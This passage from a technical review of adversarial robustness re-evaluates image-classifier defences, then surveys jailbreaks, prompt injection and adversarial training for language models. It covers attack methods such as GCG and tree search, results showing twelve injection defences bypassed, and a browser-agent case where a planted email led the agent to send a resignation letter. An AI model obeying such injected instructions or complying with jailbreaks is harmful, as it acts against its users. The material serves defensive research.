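Engstrom and colleagues then tested adversarial logit pairing, an earlier relative of TRADES. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks of at most 10 steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier, so attacks needed more steps but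 still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but said that their figures came from different, unreleased ones.

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were in 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and substantially weakened every one. Their attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the papers that introduced the defences.

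The table shows a selection from the three papers. Except where noted, the tests used CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ of about 8/255. "AT" marks defences combined with adversarial training.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, AT (2018) | 80% | 30% | Smooth substitute for the encoding in the gradient |
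| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged over the randomness |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up images (2018) | 46% | 9% | Left the clean-up out of the gradient |
| Adversarial logit pairing, ImageNet, 16/255 (2018) | 27.9% | 0.6% | Ran PGD for longer |
| k-winners-take-all, AT (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes (2020) | 57% | Under 5% | Removed unstable operations, used a margin loss |
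| Diverse ensemble, $\epsilon = 0.01$ (2020) | 48.4% | 0% | Took larger steps and more of them |
| Mixup inference, AT (2020) | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients at every step |
| ME-Net, AT (2020) | About 50% | 32% | Averaged over the randomness |

The attacks stayed within each defence's own threat model. The thirteen defences weren't chosen at random, and a weakened defence can still be of some use. Parts of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image, seem to help a little. The network trained on such images kept about 10% accuracy even without the reconstruction step. Still, the attacks weakened all thirteen defences, which is strong evidence that a developer's own adaptive attack is often too weak.

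The evaluation of mixup inference shows how a small mistake in an attack can make a weak defence look effective. Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's answers. The original evaluation averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks, each of which had been ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients before every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

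### How adversarial training fared

Plain PGD training held up best. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, who had reported 45.8% under their hardest test. Cascade adversarial training, which trains one network partly on attacks computed against an earlier one, was also as robust as reported. However, its accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.015$ was only about 15%, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

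Other defences often added nothing to adversarial training or made it worse. PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained network no extra robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone had about 50%. ME-Net had 32% accuracy, compared with over 40% for the same architecture after ordinary adversarial training.

The most extreme case was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input switch different units on and off, so the gradient describes only a minute region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. The attack needed two million gradients per image, but it reduced the network's accuracy from a claimed 50% to almost zero.

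The likely reason is that these defences also weaken the attack in the training loop, so the network never learns to handle the worst inputs. Adversarial training with an added defence therefore needs an adaptive attack before training starts as well as at the end.

PGD training has survived as a defence, but it does not make models highly robust. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) calls PGD training's performance poor but lists adversarial training among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attacks. PGD training is a strong research baseline partly because it adds nothing to the finished model. Testers have no random step or clean-up stage to work around, so standard attacks are much more likely to give an accurate result.

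### Attacks written by AI systems

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that these attacks "cannot be automated". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also concludes from their work that people should design adaptive attacks by hand.

AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark from a team led by Nicholas Carlini, gives an AI agent the code of a defence and tests whether the agent can produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence. In the first published results, agents broke more than half of the simplified defences written as exercises, but less than a quarter of those in researchers' original code. Research code is messier, and the agent has to work out which parts matter. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

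This task suits automation because success is easy to verify. The tester runs the altered image through the model and checks that the change is within the limit. But an agent's failure to find a successful attack is as hard to interpret as anyone else's, so an agent can't replace the sanity checks.

### Certification

A certificate proves that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. The share of test images that have a certificate and a correct answer is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the best attack leaves 55% accuracy and 40% of the images have both a certificate and a correct answer, robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

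The earlier calculation for the three-input logistic model is an exact certificate, since it shows that no change below $\epsilon = 0.286$ can cause an error. Deep networks rarely allow an exact calculation, so most methods compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output, though this range can be far too wide to rule out errors.

Suppose a small network has one input $x$, which the attacker can move between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. Two hidden units, $u$ and $v$, both copy $x$, and the final score is $u - v + 0.5$. The copies cancel, so the score is always 0.5 and no attack can succeed. A method that tracks each unit's range separately allows the impossible combination $u = -0.3$ and $v = 0.3$. It calculates a minimum score of $-0.1$, so it can't certify the input. In a deep network, this overestimate of the ranges accumulates from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to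 keep the ranges narrow, but this usually lowers its clean accuracy.

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, rather than tracking ranges. A large enough majority proves that no small $L_2$ change to the image could alter that label. The method works for large networks, but the proof holds only with high probability, and each certified prediction requires running the network many times.

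The guarantees have also tended to be modest. In 2018 Kannan and colleagues chose to build on adversarial training because they thought certified defences could guarantee little robustness compared with what Mądry and colleagues had measured.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. The Shadow Attack, described in the 2021 survey, makes changes that are hard to see but exceed the certified limit. The altered image gets a wrong label and a valid-looking certificate. The certificate is still mathematically correct, because small further changes wouldn't alter that label.

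## Attacks and adversarial training for language models

A large language model takes a text prompt and writes a reply. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email. Both are adversarial attacks in the sense used so far. The min-max idea also applies to text, but every part of it needs a new definition.

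### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along it almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker therefore has to search over real tokens and can't try every combination. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

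Text also has no natural counterpart to the $\epsilon$-ball. A small change to every pixel nearly always leaves an image's correct label unchanged. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewording all of it can preserve the meaning. Some threat models restrict the form of the change, for instance to adding a fixed number of tokens after the request. Others allow any rewording that preserves the harmful request.

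Finally, a reply has no correct label to compare it with, so a judge must decide whether it is harmful. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines success as a judge's verdict on the reply and the original harmful request. The judge doesn't see the attacker's rewritten prompt, because the rewriting may hide what the attacker wants.

The judge is usually another language model. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests and attacks, counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This rule prevents an incompetent model from looking safe, but it also means the attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm the replies could do.

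### What the attacker optimises

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $t$ the opening of a reply that complies with it. In a suffix attack, the attacker looks for $m$ tokens $s$ to add after the request:

$$\min_{s} \; -\log p_\theta(t \mid x \oplus s),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This is a targeted attack on the usual training loss. The model writes one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of $t$. If the model gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is about 7.5, and the first token contributes 6.9 of it. The attacker therefore gains most by getting the model to start complying.

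The target text is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, as cross-entropy was for classification errors. A model may start to comply and then write nothing harmful. The reverse also happens. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that, in a small manual sample of replies that judges had confirmed as harmful, about a fifth opened by refusing, hedging or claiming to educate before supplying the harmful content.

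The best-known way to search for an adversarial suffix is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them on the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token suffix. PAIR and TAP need no gradients. They use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target model's replies. PAIR refines single prompts, while TAP explores a branching tree of them.

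### What the defender optimises

Let $\hat{x}$ be an attacked harmful prompt, $r$ a refusal, and $(x_u, y)$ an ordinary request with a good answer. The combined loss in *HarmBench* has three parts, averaged over the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(r \mid \hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \; \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid \hat{x})\big)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

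The toward loss raises the probability of a refusal, the away loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and the utility loss keeps the model answering ordinary requests. The utility loss serves the same purpose as the clean loss, but it needs different inputs from the other two losses because the model should refuse every attacked prompt and answer every ordinary one. An image classifier's clean and adversarial losses can use the same picture, since the correct label is the same for both.

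Without the utility loss, a model could do very well on the adversarial training objective by refusing everything, like the small MNIST networks that gave every image the same label. Training data can also teach the model to refuse any request that merely resembles the harmful ones.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replace the *HarmBench* away loss with $+\log p_\theta(t \mid \hat{x})$. When the harmful reply has a probability of 0.01, the slope with respect to that probability is about 1 for the *HarmBench* loss and 100 for theirs. Their loss also has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering a probability that is already negligible. To prevent this, they make the loss almost flat below a set value. They tried the *HarmBench* loss with their own method but couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably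 useful.

### Attacking tokens inside the training loop

*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which puts GCG inside the training loop. GCG took 20 minutes to attack one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single GPU. R2D2 made 500 updates with 8 attacked prompts in each, so attacking every prompt from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. Its designers borrowed an idea from free adversarial training, which starts each attack from an earlier perturbation:

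1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout training.
2. Before each update, draw 8 of them and improve each with 5 steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the parameters on the combined loss.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool, to keep the attacks varied.

The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the resulting R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat. The Llama models differ from the R2D2 model in much more than adversarial training, so Zephyr 7B, which shares the R2D2 model's starting point and training code, is a better comparison. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr under every attack tested.

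However, the improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR and TAP. *HarmBench* concludes that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

Researchers dispute how much adversarial training harms ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5, a result *HarmBench* presents as preserving general performance. Xhonneux and colleagues note that earlier tests of usefulness often left out the chat template, the fixed markup that normally surrounds a user's message, although the safety tests included it. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful training requests. With the template in place, the R2D2 model often refused them, apparently because it had learned to react partly to the form of a request.

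### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings directly. Given a prompt's list of embeddings $E(x)$, the attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding, with $\|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon$, and looks for the changes that make the harmful reply most likely. Because embeddings are continuous, the attacker can again follow the gradient and keep each change within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The attack takes 10 gradient steps, with $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average norm of an embedding. Computing one attacked example takes about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and the full training run takes 299 times less.

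They propose two training methods. CAT uses the toward, away and utility losses. CAPO replaces them with a preference loss and needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original one, whose probabilities are written $p_0$:

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid \hat{x})}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(t \mid \hat{x})}{p_0(t \mid x)}.$$

CAPO then minimises $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant. This trains the model to favour refusal over compliance by a fixed amount more than the original model did. Because this target is finite and measured against the original model, the loss puts less pressure on the model to collapse into refusing everything. The frozen copy receives the prompt without the attack, since attacking its input as well made training unstable in a related method.

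Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and reported substantially better resistance to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts. This is encouraging because all three attacks use real text, while training used only perturbed embeddings. However, the tests covered only 40 harmful requests because the attacks require so much computation.

#### Why it might work

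Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model. The prompt consists of $N$ numerical examples of a linear relationship, and a simplified transformer has to predict the answer for one more input. During training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a suffix attack. Fu and Wang prove that

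$$\text{robust error} \leq O\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \right) + O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ in training increases the denominator and lowers the bound, even though the test attack changes the inputs rather than the embeddings.

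Fu and Wang say that this clearly explains the success of embedding attacks in training. That claim is too strong, because a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is lower, and the result covers a model trained on a substitute objective that involves no text. Their formula for the trained model also implies that, if the embedding matrix is held fixed, the model's prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. Too much adversarial training in this simple setting therefore pushes the model towards always predicting zero, the counterpart of refusing every request. A changed prompt can't mislead such a model, but the model is useless, and the leftover $O(1)$ term in the bound allows for its error.

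#### Testing the regularised version

The bound favours embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT, $\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, using four attacks that add suffixes (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN) and two that rewrite the prompt (DeepInception and PAIR). The table gives the mean success rate over the six attacks. The win rate is how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

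| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
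| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT lowered the average attack success rate on every model, including for attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. It was also quick, taking 6 to 17 minutes per model. But quality fell severely in some cases, with Mistral's win rate dropping from 91.0% to 15.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT maintained usefulness, but most of their measures were multiple-choice tests, and a model can keep its knowledge while becoming much worse at writing helpful answers.

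ER-CAT had mixed results. Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their quality but lost a little robustness, while Llama 2 and Qwen became more robust but lost a little quality. On Llama 3.1, average robustness hardly changed, but the win rate fell by another 16 points. Gemma did slightly worse on both measures.

These differences may not all come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could improve the quality of ordinary answers, though it is less likely to explain Llama 2's greater robustness. They also varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear trend. Running ER-CAT without the penalty but at the same weight would show how much the penalty contributes.

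### Perturbing internal activations

A developer can also place the attack deeper in the network. Each layer of a language model produces *activations*, lists of numbers that represent the text so far. *Latent adversarial training* splits the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into a reply. The attacker changes what passes between them:

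$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, r, t)} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*), \, r\big), \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), \, t\big).$$

In targeted latent adversarial training, the attack makes the harmful reply $t$ more likely, and the developer trains the model to give the harmless reply $r$ regardless. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes this method. The attack uses PGD to alter the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Training needs pairs of harmless and harmful replies to the same prompts, and including ordinary data helps preserve the model's usefulness.

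An earlier version used an untargeted attack, which only raised the loss on the desired reply. Xhonneux and colleagues report that in some cases it helped models forget triggers planted by poisoning the training data. Unknown triggers are hard to address with prompt-based training because the developer would have to guess a trigger to include it. An attack on the activations may imitate the trigger's effect without anyone finding the text that causes it.

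### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

In the image experiments, developers usually trained and tested on the same set of allowed perturbations, so a low enough worst-case loss over that set meant that no attack in the test could succeed. Adversarial training on embeddings or latent activations doesn't give this guarantee for typed prompts, because the perturbations used in training only partly overlap with those an attacker can produce by typing.

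Many perturbed embeddings and activations correspond to no possible prompt, so training uses some of the model's capacity to resist attacks that no user could type. A rewritten prompt can also move the activations much further than $\epsilon$ or change the number of tokens, which places it outside the perturbations covered in training. The developer therefore has to test with real text whether the protection carries over. The transfer that Fu and Wang measured is good evidence for the six attacks they used, but results could differ for other attacks.

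One way to narrow the gap is to mix the two kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to CAT's embedding attacks and takes about as long to run. The same paper describes a 2025 result that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes of quadratically greater length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length the model can withstand. Searching for short suffixes takes less compute, so this would make token attacks more practical during training.

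Embedding attacks are a shortcut for training a closed model, but they are a real threat to an open one, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can alter the embeddings directly instead of searching for a prompt. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) studies such attacks on open models and puts no limit on the size of the change. There is no reason to expect a model trained against changes of 5% of the average embedding length to withstand unlimited ones.

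### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The robustness figures above come from standard attacks, most of them designed before the defences existed. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and much larger computing budgets. They adapted four general methods to the defences: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes prompts and is trained on their scores to propose better ones.

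| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add an optimised protective prompt | Up to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model further | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model further | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Train the model further | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% |
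| PIGuard | Screen text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compare two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the input disrupts a secret task | Every case tested |

The defences were tested on different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an optimiser can learn to fool an automated judge instead of the model.

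Human attackers together succeeded in every scenario they tried, including a selected subset on which the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people were competing with one algorithm. Still, it shows a difference from images, where PGD finds adversarial examples far better than a person can. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

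#### Defences trained on attack data

Of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are the closest to adversarial training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it is working on. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark.

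Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal activations break down when it starts to produce harmful content. It is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because no attack searches for the worst prompt at each update. Xu and colleagues tested it separately against 13 standard attacks. It cut their success rates by an average of 71% on a Mistral model and 77% on a Llama model, with reductions ranging from 23% to 100% depending on the attack and model. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it. The two studies used different set-ups, but the contrast shows how much a defence's measured robustness can depend on the attacks chosen to test it.

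### Collected attacks and attacks optimised in the loop

Nasr and colleagues argue from the three trained defences that training on a fixed collection of attacks, or on weak ones, does not generalise. They say that only optimising the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and that this robustness covers only the space of attacks used in the optimisation.

Their experiments support the first half of the argument as it applies to text. All three defences trained on attack data failed. An attacker who can see how a model responds has no reason to use only the attacks that the developer trained on.

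The second half comes from work on images. None of the twelve defences was a model trained to refuse using attacks optimised at every update, and the study didn't test R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector tuned with a min-max objective to catch attackers who adapt to it. The new attack bypassed it every time. Data Sentinel detects prompt injections rather than refusing harmful requests, so this one failure doesn't show that models trained this way to refuse would also fail, but it is evidence against the idea that a min-max objective is enough.

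Attacks optimised during training must also be strong, as the failures of FGSM training on images showed, and strong attacks are hard to produce for text. R2D2 runs 5 steps of GCG per prompt before each update, while an attacker typically runs 500, and even then GCG is often less effective than a skilled human attacker.

The difference in threat models may matter most. An attacker limited to an $L_\infty$ ball stays within the space that PGD searches, whereas someone writing a prompt can switch from suffixes to stories, other languages or long conversations. R2D2's results fit this account, since its gains are largest against GCG and smaller against other kinds of attack.

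Attacks optimised during training are still the better choice in principle, because they adjust as the model changes. The evidence for text shows that training on them helps against standard attacks, but it doesn't yet show that the resulting models withstand adaptive ones. A fair test would train two copies of one model, one on collected attacks and the other on attacks optimised during training, and run the same reinforcement-learning attack on both.

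### Evaluations of finished models in 2026

Recent evaluations show how vulnerable current, finished models are. Developers combine many safety methods in these models, so a low attack success rate can't be credited to adversarial training alone.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks' mean success rate ranged from 16.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% against Mistral 7B. But the strongest attack succeeded 68.5% of the time against o1-mini and 79.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the mean was 23.2%. Another attack succeeded on over 90% of attempts against several older models but never against o1-mini.

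#### Three frontier models

Franco tested three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker had access only to the models' replies. An uncensored open model generated the attacks, and a panel of five models from different companies checked every apparent success. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five confirmed it.

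Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a template, succeeded on at most 0.17% of attempts against the two models they were tested on. Two other attacks, which were run on all three models, succeeded more often. One was TAP, the tree search, and the other rewrote each request once using human persuasion techniques.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
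| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Both attacks, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

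Fable 5 resisted tree-search attacks better than Opus 4.8 mainly because it more often gave no reply. An empty reply does no harm, but a model that often gives one may also fail on harmless requests, and an attack success rate doesn't measure those failures. Under persuasion attacks, the models differed greatly in resistance even when they replied.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest rate under Franco's rule. Franco used a newer attacking model on it than on the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Franco considers the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 reliable but its exact size uncertain. Fable 5.1 did better on requests concerning child safety, where the success rate under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

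The attacks that Franco calls "adaptive" revise their prompts in response to a model's replies, but they aren't adapted to the design of its defences. The tree search was also shallow, with a depth of 3. Franco's rates therefore aren't comparable with the 90% and above that Nasr and colleagues reached with attacks tuned to each defence. The rates in Franco's tests are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve against the models alone. Filters around a deployed product would make attacks harder.

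#### How much depends on the judge

A faulty judge can create a false difference between models' attack success rates. In a small study of open models, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A judge that checked for set refusal phrases put the attack success rate at 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model judged the content of the replies instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

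Much of the false gap came from punctuation. The first judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. It counted at least 49 such refusals by Llama 3.1 as successful attacks. Counting them as refusals lowers the model's attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

The definition of harm made an even larger difference. Across all seven models, 29.1% of replies were harmful counting partly harmful ones, but only 2.6% excluding them. Nobody has validated the second judge against human labels, so both figures are tentative. Disguised requests produced the highest rate of harmful replies of any attack on these small models, at 62.3%, although the judge rated only 7.1% of the replies as fully harmful. Similar attacks almost never worked on the frontier models Franco tested, where a much stricter panel judged the replies.

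Size alone doesn't seem to make language models robust. Niloy and Rahaman found no significant relationship between size and attack success, though seven models are too few to rule one out. *HarmBench* had earlier compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no correlation. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. But most of these models hadn't been trained on optimised attacks, so the comparisons don't show whether larger language models would gain more from adversarial training, as larger image networks do.

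## What each is used for, and when

Over a model's life, adversarial training and attacks alternate, and different people take part at each stage.

### From the first training run to retraining

| Stage | What happens | Who does it, with what access | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial training, with attacks on the current model | The developer, usually with full access | Which saved copy to keep |
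| Testing before release | Attacks on the fixed model | The developer's testers with full access, and invited outsiders with less | Whether to release the model, retrain it or add safeguards |
| Deployment | Attacks on the finished product | Criminals, customers, researchers and competitors, mostly by sending inputs | What the developer must block now, and what can wait for the next version |
| Retraining | Adversarial training on the weaknesses found so far, then new attacks | The developer, with full access | Whether the new version should replace the old one |

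Adversarial training usually begins at or near the start of an image classifier's training, whereas the language-model methods in the previous section all start from a model that can already generate text.

The target also changes at deployment, from the model alone to a product with filters, permission checks and sometimes human staff. An attack that works on the model may therefore fail against the product.

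### What people use attacks for

To measure robustness, a tester needs a fixed set of inputs and a fixed attack budget, so that results for two versions of a model are comparable. To find faults, the tester looks for new kinds of failure, and one example of each is enough.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of such a fault. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

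Attacks can also supply training data, which has to be plentiful and varied. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes four attacks that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini models. Three search for a few injections that work very well. The fourth shows a language model some of these injections and asks it to adapt them to new situations. This attack produces thousands of injections in many writing styles, and the team used it mainly to make training data.

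A real attacker wants one cheap input that works on many victims. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. Early users of Atlas publicly demonstrated working attacks on it, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons (Fortune, 2025). Competitors look for flaws too. Brave, a browser company, had disclosed one in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to a later Fortune article (2025).

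### Adversarial training without an attacker

Researchers mainly use adversarial training to harden a model against a stated threat, but they have also used it to improve results on unattacked inputs.

#### Regularisation

A regulariser is a change to training that helps a model do better on new data, usually by stopping it from fitting its training examples too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial training have this effect on MNIST, where the larger of the two networks they trained this way reached an average test error of 0.782%.

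That average came from five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. It was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but it was statistically indistinguishable from another method's 0.79%. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that if a model already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

The regularisation benefit has mostly failed to carry over to harder datasets. Bunzel found that adversarially trained models nearly always have lower clean accuracy on these datasets than ordinary models. Regularisation alone is therefore a poor reason to train a photograph classifier adversarially.

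#### Features for other tasks

In transfer learning, developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as starting points for twelve such tasks, measuring accuracy only on unaltered images.

The robust networks did better than the ordinary ones on all twelve tasks when only a new final layer was trained. The gain was 21 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%) but under 0.3 points on three of the tasks. When the whole network was retrained, the average gain was only about 0.75 points, and the ordinary networks were slightly ahead on two tasks. A developer who can retrain the whole network therefore has much less to gain from starting with a robust one.

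The robust networks transferred better despite being less accurate on ImageNet. In one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. Among networks trained at the same $\epsilon$, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

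The best $\epsilon$ depended on the task. With an $L_2$ limit, it was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. A robust network learns to ignore changes smaller than $\epsilon$, so it can discard details that a task needs. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, so the enlarged images have little fine detail to lose.

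To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR size and then enlarged them again. After this change, the relationship between $\epsilon$ and accuracy was similar across the datasets. A developer should therefore choose $\epsilon$ by trying several values on the new task, but the best value for transfer may be too small to protect against a serious attacker.

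### Google DeepMind's programme for Gemini

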